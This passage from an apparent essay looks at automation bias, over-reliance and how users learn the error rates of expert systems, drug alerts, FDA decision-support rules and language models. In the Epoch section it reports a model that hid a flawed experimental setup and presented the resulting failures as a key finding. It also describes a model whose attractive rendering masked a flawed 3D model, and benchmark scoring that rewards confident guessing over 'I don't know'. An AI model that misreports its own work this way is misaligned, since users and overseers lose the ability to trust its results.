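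Quick Medical Reference let doctors consult INTERNIST-1's database directly. Where a textbook might call a symptom "common" in a disease, the database gave a number for its frequency. The program could also list diseases that fitted a few findings. Schwartz and colleagues note that these lists were usually too long to narrow down a diagnosis, but doctors could use them as checklists to make sure they hadn't overlooked anything.

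A program could also criticise a plan that the doctor had made. Schwartz and colleagues consider this far easier than producing a plan. There are more than three billion ways to choose six organisms from MYCIN's list of 120, whereas a program that criticises has to examine only the doctor's plan. The doctor also forms an opinion before seeing the program's output, which should make automation bias less likely. If the program misses a problem, the patient is usually no worse off than without the program, unless the doctor takes a lack of criticism as approval, as the students in Galletta's spell-checking experiment seem to have done.

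Other programs stayed in use because they did one narrow job, such as interpreting breathing tests or the results of electrophoresis, a laboratory method for separating proteins. Each job has a limited set of inputs, so a case is much less likely to fall outside the program's rules without anyone noticing.

### Alerts that doctors learned to ignore

Drug alerts brought computer criticism of doctors' decisions into everyday medicine. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software compares the order with the patient's record and warns of an allergy, a duplicate or a dangerous combination. For example, it might warn a doctor who orders a non-selective beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, for a patient with asthma. The software already has the patient's data, so the doctor doesn't have to answer a long series of questions, as MYCIN required.

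A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The range is wide partly because hospitals use different alerts and researchers count them differently.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Suppose a doctor receives 100 alerts, five of which call for a change, and overrides 90. If the doctor reads them carefully, the ten accepted alerts may include all five that matter. If the doctor clicks at random, he or she will override an average of four and a half of the five. The override rate is 90% in both cases, so it doesn't measure how many patients are at risk.

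Doctors who have seen many useless alerts are more likely to click through new ones carelessly, which hospitals call alert fatigue. This is the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley expected false alarms to cause. It becomes under-reliance when a doctor dismisses a useful warning out of habit.

The false alarms, like MYCIN's brittleness, come from rules that leave out relevant conditions. A simple interaction rule lists two drugs but omits the dose, how long the patient has safely taken both, and whether the doctor is already monitoring the risk. In MYCIN, such omissions led to advice that looked normal, but most doctors can see that the resulting alerts are unnecessary. Each unnecessary alert does little harm, but together they make the necessary ones less effective.

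Suppliers also have a reason to include too many warnings. A supplier may be blamed for an injury if it leaves one out, while doctors are the ones who have to read the extras. A hospital can correct this by letting only the most dangerous combinations interrupt an order and showing the rest at the side of the screen, so that more of the interruptions deserve attention. But the hospital shouldn't remove an alert merely because doctors usually override it, since they may be overriding a good warning along with the bad ones.

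### Can a doctor review the reasons?

American law turned the retreat from machine verdicts into a legal test. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains the four conditions that the software has to meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
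- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, ordinary test results and treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition rules out the Greek Oracle. The FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022, and the law firm Akin Gump noted in *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* that the guidance was much narrower than the 2019 draft. The agency revised it in January 2026. The table compares the two versions, taking the 2022 text from Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*.

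| Software | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a professional one specific recommendation | Regulated | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Supports an urgent decision | Regulated, under the third condition | Regulated, under the fourth condition |
| Warns of drug interactions and allergies | Exempt if the professional can review the basis | Same |
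| Advises patients directly | Counts as a device | Same |

The 2022 version based its treatment of single recommendations on automation bias, on the grounds that people accept a single answer more readily than one option from a list. That is plausible, but the rule also gave developers a reason to add weaker options to a good recommendation. The 2026 change removes that incentive, at some risk that doctors will follow a single answer too easily. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA made the change without asking for public comment and that the agency's commissioner wanted to cut unnecessary regulation.

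One of the FDA's new examples of software it does not intend to regulate closely resembles MYCIN. The program recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. MYCIN itself might still count as a device when advising on meningitis, because bacterial meningitis can kill within hours. The FDA regulates urgent advice because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review it, and two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras, add in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that automation bias increases under time pressure. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not defined which decisions are time-critical.

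To make a review possible, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, how they developed and tested it, and for which groups of patients its performance is unknown or uneven. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data about the individual patient. These recommendations address brittleness by asking developers for the statement of limits that MYCIN's rules lacked. But developers can describe only the limits they know about, and MYCIN's developers might not have listed the cholera problem.

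The condition also concerns what a doctor is able to review, and the errors left in signed dictated notes suggest that busy doctors may review less than that. The four conditions set no limit on false alarms either, so ordinary drug alerts can stay exempt even if doctors dismiss nearly all of them.

In 2026 the FDA asked for comments on medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models. Its discussion paper proposes assessing these devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The agency received hundreds of responses, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

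Organisations representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is strong for brittleness, because a single doctor sees too few unusual patients to learn where a program's range ends, while a developer can test thousands of unusual cases before selling it. It is weaker for errors that depend on facts the program never receives, because only somebody who has examined the patient is likely to notice them.

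## How users learn a tool's error rate, and how long it took

To apply the checking rule, doctors and other users need to know how often a tool errs, but most can only estimate this from the errors they notice.

### What a user can infer from the errors they notice

Suppose a tool errs in a share e of its uses (the p of the checking rule), and its user notices a share d of those errors, whether by checking or by chance. The user then sees errors at the rate

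e × d.

If a tool errs 5% of the time and its user notices one error in five, the error rate looks like 1%.

A 1% error rate is hard to tell from zero. If errors occur independently, the chance of 100 uses without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a tool has a 5% error rate and a user notices only one error in five, the user notices errors in 1% of uses. That user has the same 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 100 uses, although the tool makes five errors on average over that many uses.

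A run of n uses without an error limits how high the error rate can plausibly be. If the rate is e, the chance of such a run is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives e of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. If the user notices only a share d of the errors, the bound rises to 3/(n × d).

| Uses without a noticed error | Upper bound if the user notices every error | Upper bound if the user notices one in five |
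|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 1% |

Someone who uses a tool once a day needs ten months to establish that its error rate is below 1% if they notice every error, and just over four years if they notice one in five. Learning where errors cluster takes even longer. If one in ten of a clerk's invoices is handwritten, the clerk has to process 3,000 invoices to see 300 handwritten ones.

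Users also can't work out d from their own experience, because they would have to count the errors they missed. They need an independent answer key, such as the pages of known numbers that Kriesel ran through the Xerox machines.

This helps to explain why most radiologists in Quint's department thought that 10% or fewer of their signed reports contained confusing errors, when the actual figure was about 23%. If radiologists learn of two in five of these errors, an error rate of 23% looks like 9%. They find their own errors especially hard to see because they already missed them when they first read the report.

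Users can also overestimate an error rate if they notice failures more than successes. Suppose autocorrect gets 5% of its corrections wrong, and a typist notices all the bad ones but only a fifth of the good ones. Of every 100 corrections, the typist notices five bad ones and 19 good ones, so the error rate looks like 21%.

### Relying on an aid that people know is fallible

A more accurate estimate of the error rate may not be enough to change what people do. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told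 these students that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right.

There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
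| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for those without it, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. They still did better overall, because they gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and only about six fewer on the events where the aid failed.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%, so they thought it failed about three times as often as it did. The noticing model would predict the opposite mistake, but these students had been warned in advance, and they may have remembered the failures better than the successes.

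Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. But a student who catches a wrong instruction both avoids the error and learns that it happened, so this doesn't show that distrust made them careful. Students who felt the aid had taken some responsibility off them made more errors of both kinds.

Some of the missed events may have come from a reasonable decision to watch the gauges less closely. The joystick needed constant attention, and the students were earning course credit, so missing a gauge had little consequence for them. This is a weaker excuse for following a wrong instruction, since the gauge that contradicted it was on the same screen. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that professional pilots made the same kind of error in another simulation. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they said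 afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to justify doing so.

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 more students. Those who learned about both kinds of error in training followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message or giving the pilot a partner. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events, probably because people can check a wrong instruction but have nothing to check when an event is unannounced. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can hide such differences, and that training does not address every cause.

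### Complacency with steady automation

People may also become less watchful as they get used to a tool. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main condition, participants did two tasks by hand while software monitored the gauges. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose software alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether the software's reliability was constant or alternating.

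*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on a test with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants the software always caught 14 of them, for others it always caught nine, and for the rest it switched between the two levels every block. After the fourth block, the group with changing reliability caught more than 80% of the faults that the software missed, while detection in the constant groups stayed low. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant groups improved but still caught fewer faults than the group with changing reliability.

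The level of reliability itself made no significant difference. People whose software missed seven faults in every block were no more alert than people whose software missed two, even though they had more failures to learn from.

One explanation is that people who looked at the gauges less often saw fewer failures, because a fault that nobody caught corrected itself after ten seconds. Seeing fewer failures then made it seem safe to look even less. Changes in reliability may have interrupted this process. The researchers' own explanation is that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the device's steady behaviour reinforces this view.

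The word "complacency" may be a little unfair to the participants. The researchers had told them to focus on the other two tasks because the software would monitor the gauges, although participants were also supposed to catch anything it missed. But many people use everyday tools in similar conditions. Autocorrect, for example, behaves much the same from day to day, and typists are usually thinking about what they want to write.

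### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

Failures were easy to overlook in the flight simulations. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied what happens when people see every error next to the right answer. In their five studies, 2,367 participants forecast either how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers.

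Depending on the condition, participants first saw the results of a statistical model's forecasts, of a person's forecasts (usually their own), of both, or of neither. They then chose whether the model or the person would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in all five studies. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the data from the largest study, gives these counts:

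| Forecasts the participants had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| The person's only | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's only | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

In that study, people's forecasts were wrong by an average of 8.3 places in the ranking and the model's by 4.3. Participants would have earned an average bonus of 49 cents using the model's forecasts, compared with 30 cents using their own. Seeing the model's errors made people less willing to choose it, but seeing their own larger errors did not make them less willing to choose their own forecasts.

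Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allow the comparison, even the people who saw it do better were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its forecasts.

The setting differs from everyday use in two ways that probably increased the aversion. Participants had to choose one forecaster and could not correct the model or use it only where it did well. The model was also visibly wrong nearly every time, and its estimates of business students' class rank were off by more than 20 percentiles on average. A spelling corrector that is right 99 times in 100 makes a much better impression on its users.

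Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who forgives their own bad choice of route but loses confidence in a sat nav that makes the same mistake. Many drivers may react this way at first, but the continued popularity of sat navs suggests that the reaction seldom lasts. Research cited in *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (2024) found that people were less averse to an algorithm if they could adjust its output even slightly, and that regular feedback on its success could gradually reduce their aversion. Drivers can adjust a sat nav's route by ignoring a turning, and they find out on each trip whether it got them there.

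The visibility of errors may explain much of the difference between these results and Skitka's. People gave up on a model when they could see all its errors, while Skitka's participants followed an aid whose errors they had to look for. The tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure. But if this explanation is right, a new version of a tool that makes fewer errors could still increase over-reliance if those errors are all harder to notice.

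### When an update changes the errors

A new version can also make what users have learned out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a program's predictions for elderly patients. An update raises the program's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts its predictions for them.

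In one experiment, workers played an online game in which they decided whether objects were defective. An AI recommended an answer for each object, and workers could either accept it or get a guaranteed correct answer but earn nothing for that object. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. The AI was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its recommendations earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

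The game lasted 150 rounds, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. If the update only removed errors, so that Marvin still failed on small blue squares but no longer on large ones, workers earned more. If it introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right, they did worse than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80%.

The payments show why new errors did so much damage. A worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so the update was worth at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single wrong answer while learning the new pattern cost 16 cents, more than the update could add.

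Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

The researchers trained programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was more accurate each time, but C ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. A mature product would probably change less between versions, because it would start with far more than 200 examples. They also found that developers could raise C by adding a penalty for new errors during training, with little loss of accuracy up to a point.

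Few companies tell users which errors an update has added. The iPhone owner who felt he had to "re-teach" his keyboard after an update could not know which of his habits still worked.

### The five tools compared

The experiments lasted a few hours at most, whereas people have been using the five tools for decades.

| Tool | First wide use | Early record of its errors | Main remedy | Later evidence that errors persist |
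|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrect | Early 1990s in word processors, late 2000s on phones | "Cupertino" for "cooperation", in print by 2000 | Marking changes and letting the typist undo them | Complaints about iPhone keyboards in 2026 |
| OCR | 1960s in post offices, 1990s at home | Machines could sort only 2% of hand-addressed mail in 1997 | Passing doubtful text to people | About 2.3 million address images a day still went to keyers in 2024 |
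| Speech recognition | 1990s | Errors in 35% of signed radiology reports in a 2007 study | Review by the speaker or a second person | Errors in 31% of AI scribes' notes in a 2026 test |
| Satellite navigation | Early 2000s | Lorries in unsuitable lanes, with warning signs from about 2007 | Correcting the map and adding missing road attributes | A main road in Scotland wrongly shown as closed in 2026 |
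| Expert systems | 1980s, in companies and hospitals | 18 of 43 diagnoses missed in a 1982 test | Narrower tasks, with a person making the decision | Doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug alerts in a 2006 review |

The gaps between these dates do not measure how long users took to learn. The early records are only the ones that somebody published, and the products changed so much that a row can cover very different tools. A radiologist's dictation program in 2007 and an AI scribe in 2026 both recognise speech, but a doctor who had learned to catch the first one's wrong words would still have to learn that the second can record an examination that never took place.

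Remedies sometimes came before the errors. By 1957, before post offices used OCR widely, Chow had worked out when a reading machine should reject a character, because engineers expected misreadings from the start. When nobody expected the errors, a remedy had to wait until someone noticed them and someone with control over the tool acted. The Xerox bug was eight years old when Kriesel found it, but the first patches followed within a month. With gene names in Excel, the long delay came after someone noticed the problem. The genes were renamed 15 years after it was first described.

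### Did users get better?

Researchers have no agreed standard for calibrated reliance, so it is hard to say when users have finished learning. Skitka's students, for example, trusted the aid too little if the test is whether their estimates matched its reliability, but relied on it too much if the test is whether they rejected its wrong instructions. If the test is whether they did better with the aid than without it, they used it well enough to benefit.

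Studies that followed the same users for years are also rare. Dahmani retested 13 drivers after three years, but she measured their spatial memory, not whether they had become better at spotting a bad route. Qadir and Mumtaz list long-term effects among the gaps in research on AI tutors.

Comparing medical studies from different decades gives little sign that users have become better at resisting bad advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing bad advice. A 2012 review had found rates of 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The tasks and doctors differed, so this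 comparison is weak evidence and doesn't prove that nothing changed. In the 2026 study, more experienced experts relied less on the AI. Experience may help people resist bad advice, but it could also make them ignore good advice.

A fall in accidents or complaints would not show that users have learned to catch errors, because the tools have also improved. The share of uses in which an error gets past the user is e × (1 − d), where e is the tool's error rate and d is the share of errors that users notice. If e falls from 5% to 1% while d stays at 20%, this share falls from 4% to 0.8%, although users have learned nothing. If users also became less careful, and d fell from 60% to 20% over the same period, the share would still fall from 2% to 0.8%. An organisation could check whether users have improved by planting known errors in a tool's output every few months and recording how many the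 same people catch.

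## How language models err, and whether earlier experience carries over

Each of the five older tools did one kind of job, while a language model can draft a contract, explain a diagnosis and write a program. As with the older tools, users learn how often it errs mainly from the errors they notice, and how many they notice depends partly on how the model produces its text.

### One token at a time

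A language model writes in a loop:

1. Software splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "DEEPSEEK", for example, may become D, EEP, SEE and K.
2. A neural network reads these tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness.
4. It adds that token to the text and starts again, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

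Dictation software also contained a language model, but it could only choose among words that fitted the recorded sound. A chatbot answering from memory has no recording to fit. If its training text often mentioned Einstein's birthday, it will give the right date a high probability. For an obscure person, it may spread the probability over many dates and pick one. The reader sees a date in both cases. An invented answer that the model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

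In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to the two stages of training. Generating one word at a time does force a model that has written "was born on" to continue with something, but they don't blame hallucinations on this, because people also produce one word at a time.

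In the first stage, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this leads to errors even if every statement in the collection is true. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half false, that somebody has to sort. A language model can do the sorting by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. If it rarely generated false statements, it would also sort well. But nobody can sort birthdays that follow no pattern and never appeared in the training text, so the model must generate some false ones. In symbols,

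generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − v − δ,

where v is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones (under 1% for birthdays) and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. The first stage of training tends to make δ small.

How often a model gets facts wrong depends on how many of them are rare. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem behind this estimate uses reasoning from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations seen exactly once. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theorem counted a statement as a fact if it appeared in the documents the model was learning from, whether or not it was true.

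These results apply only to models that have not yet had the second stage of training. A program that answered questions from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The second stage could make models behave more like that program, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

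Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and would guess right on one in ten of the others. A model that responds "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60, while one that guesses scores 64 and ranks higher on the leaderboard, despite giving 36 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. An answer with probability p of being right then earns

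p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a mistake costs one point, so the guessing model's score falls to 28 while the honest one keeps its 60.

This is another form of Chow's rule for reading machines. Ordinary grading penalizes "I don't know" (r) as much as an error (e), so the confidence threshold for answering, 1 − r/e, is zero, and the model should always answer. The US Postal Service's contract with Lockheed Martin avoided this mistake by rewarding accuracy as well.

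The argument about grading is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives and a survey of tests. An experiment that trained the same model under both scoring systems would be stronger evidence. The new scoring helps only if a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well after the first stage of training and less well after the second.

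### A profile that is hard to learn

Hallucinations are silent errors. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a plausible title and a year, all wrong. The three answers differed, so asking again or trying another model can expose some made-up answers. But a model that makes the same mistake every time will pass this check, and scanning a page twice on Kriesel's Xerox machines had the same weakness.

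People often judge a colleague's reliability by how hard the task is. This works badly for language models, because their abilities form what researchers call a jagged frontier. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as failing at things people find easy while succeeding at things they find hard. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave two examples of easy things that models fail at: counting the objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in a long task.

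Such failures can have causes that users are unlikely to guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked the DeepSeek model in ten trials how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3". The model receives text as tokens rather than separate letters. A later DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer.

Being unlike a person need not make a tool hard to use. Anthis and colleagues point out that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of language, yet people know exactly what to expect from it. With a language model, the pattern is harder to learn for several reasons:

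- Wording matters. Some models solve a familiar riddle but fail when somebody rephrases it, so a user who has tested one version of a question may know little about how the model will handle another.
- The tasks have no fixed range. Nobody can list all the requests people will make, which makes brittleness harder to map than it was for MYCIN.
- Models differ. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's model scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and lower in programming.
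- Models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by the middle of November. Someone who used the first version once a day and never saw an error could have concluded only that its error rate was probably below about 4%.

Capabilities also change quickly. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. A person who gave up on these systems in 2025 may now rely on them too little. The kinds of errors change too. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest model's jaggedness, or unevenness across tasks, no longer consists of simple errors or hallucinations, which makes it harder to describe. People who learned to distrust chatbots because they miscounted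 letters will need another way to tell when a model may be wrong.

### What recent tests mean for a person checking the output

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements for its employees. They call this a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

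A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models reached the employee standard. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This is one organisation's work, judged by its own standards, but a buyer should not assume that a model at the top of the benchmarks can do a job unsupervised.

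At a score of 65%, a report that has to meet 20 requirements will fail about seven of them, and a checker has to check all 20 because they don't know which seven. Reading the report may not be enough to find the errors. In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The result looked clear in the write-up, and a reader would have had to look at the settings or the raw output to discover the mistake.

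Using another AI to check the work has not solved this. The Decoder reports that automatic judges on the Remote Labor Index ranked the models in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its correct score. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the building, but its actual 3D model was flawed. Checking the model properly required opening the 3D file in the right software.

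Results in physics are very different. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, got 49 right. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and the model had been right in every such case.

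Checking a model against an expert therefore needs more care once the model is more accurate than the expert. Suppose the model gets 2% of problems wrong and the expert 5%, independently, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 7% of problems, and the model will be right in 71% of those disagreements. An expert who always overrules the model would raise the error rate from 2% to 5%. A disagreement is a good reason to work through the problem again, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

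Automatic marking has the same problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that a model had repeatedly failed. In the three tests drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 failures they reviewed were due to faults in the marking, the answer key or the question. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key expressed the same quantity as √6P/18. For these tests the physicists reviewed only answers marked wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that the graders had marked right.

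The errors that remained in Chandra and colleagues' study also differed between models. Some of the weaker models applied five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem, which an expert would notice at once. Claude Opus 5.5, which got 46 right, made subtler mistakes. In one problem it used starting data from a relevant published paper instead of the data the question specified. If this pattern is general, checkers will find a smaller share of errors as models improve, so d in the checking rule will fall along with p.

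Both sets of results can be true because the tasks differ. The physics problems stated their conditions and had one final answer. The researchers ran each model once and marked only that answer. Epoch's tasks did not specify what mattered, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that required judgment. A checker should therefore probably spend more time on the model's choices than on its arithmetic.

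### The argument from precedent

People who expect society to cope with these errors often appeal to history. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People adapted to earlier tools that made mistakes.
2. They could do so because the errors were visible, the tasks were narrow, the tools were stable and feedback came quickly.
3. Language models meet these conditions well enough.
4. People will therefore adapt to language models too.

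The first premise is broadly true of tools that stayed in use, partly because tools that people can't learn to live with tend to disappear. MYCIN, for example, never reached hospital wards. "People" also has to include designers and institutions, such as the committee that renamed the genes.

The second premise fits typists and drivers well. It also helps explain why the Xerox bug, whose errors were almost invisible, lasted eight years. But the four conditions are not strictly necessary, because Xerox and the naming committee removed errors that most users never learned to see. Stability also has a drawback, since steady software made people less watchful in Parasuraman's flight simulations.

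Whether the third premise holds depends on what people use the model for. Computer code is one of the uses where it holds best, because a programmer can run the code. SWE-bench, a popular test of programming ability, grades a model's repair to software by running small checks called unit tests. Personal advice is close to the worst case.

| Condition | Code with good tests | Advice on health, money or law |
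|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | A failed test shows that something is wrong | Bad advice can read just like good advice |
| Narrow task | The tests define much of what the program must do | The right answer may depend on facts the user left out |
| Stable tool | Models change, but the same tests work on the next one | Experience with the old model may no longer apply |
| Quick feedback | Seconds or minutes | Months, years or never |

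Under the checking rule, p × d × L > c, a check is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Running existing tests costs almost nothing, so it is worthwhile even if the model seldom errs. Suppose, however, that a chatbot's tax advice is wrong 3% of the time, a mistake costs £2,000, and an accountant charges £200 and catches nine errors in ten. The accountant's check prevents an expected loss of only £54. It would be worth paying for only if a mistake cost more than about £7,400, so most users would reasonably skip it, and many of those given wrong advice would never find out.

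Tests, however, miss whatever their author didn't think of, and a model that writes both the program and the tests may build the same misunderstanding into both. Some parts of advice are easy to check, such as whether a cited court case exists, though lawyers have often failed to check.

### Would gradual adoption give people time?

The best-known argument for gradual adaptation is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant (quoted in Watters, 2026, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*).

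*AI as Normal Technology* separates four steps: the invention of new methods, the innovation that turns them into products, adoption by a person or firm, and diffusion through society. Diffusion can require changes to organisations, norms and laws, so it may be slow even when invention is fast. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories and stresses the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably.

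Their thesis is mainly about AI's effects on the economy and society, but it also implies that if hospitals and banks adopt language models slowly, they have time to find out where these fail and to write rules before much depends on the models. Fortune (2026) reports a compatible view from MIT researchers, who thought in April 2026 that widespread automation might still be some way off where errors have serious consequences.

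*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by the blogger oliviahelens, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is logically sound, and it also applies to the argument from precedent. Evidence of how people coped with certain kinds of errors in five older tools can't establish that language models belong in the same group.

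A more practical objection is that adoption has not been slow everywhere. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that casual use spreads faster than use in safety-critical work, but this distinction protects people less than it seems to. A hospital may spend years testing a model before letting it advise doctors, while a patient can describe the same symptoms to a chatbot at home, with no second reader and no rule about when to check the answer.

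In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI companions and some harmful effects of chatbots' flattery surprised most observers, while the expected manipulation of elections had not happened. They do not claim that society will foresee such problems. If AI spreads slowly, institutions would have longer to notice them, but someone would still have to look for them.

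Epoch's experience is a small example of how that can work. Its staff had a written standard and marked the models' output by hand. They found that Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so they handed over part of that job.

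## Experiments on how people rely on language models

Epoch's staff could grade a model's work because they already knew what good work looked like. Most people ask chatbots about things they don't know, and recent experiments have tested whether they can still learn how much to trust the answers.

### Five conversations with an advisor

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four preregistered experiments, meaning that they published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The experiments followed the same basic steps:

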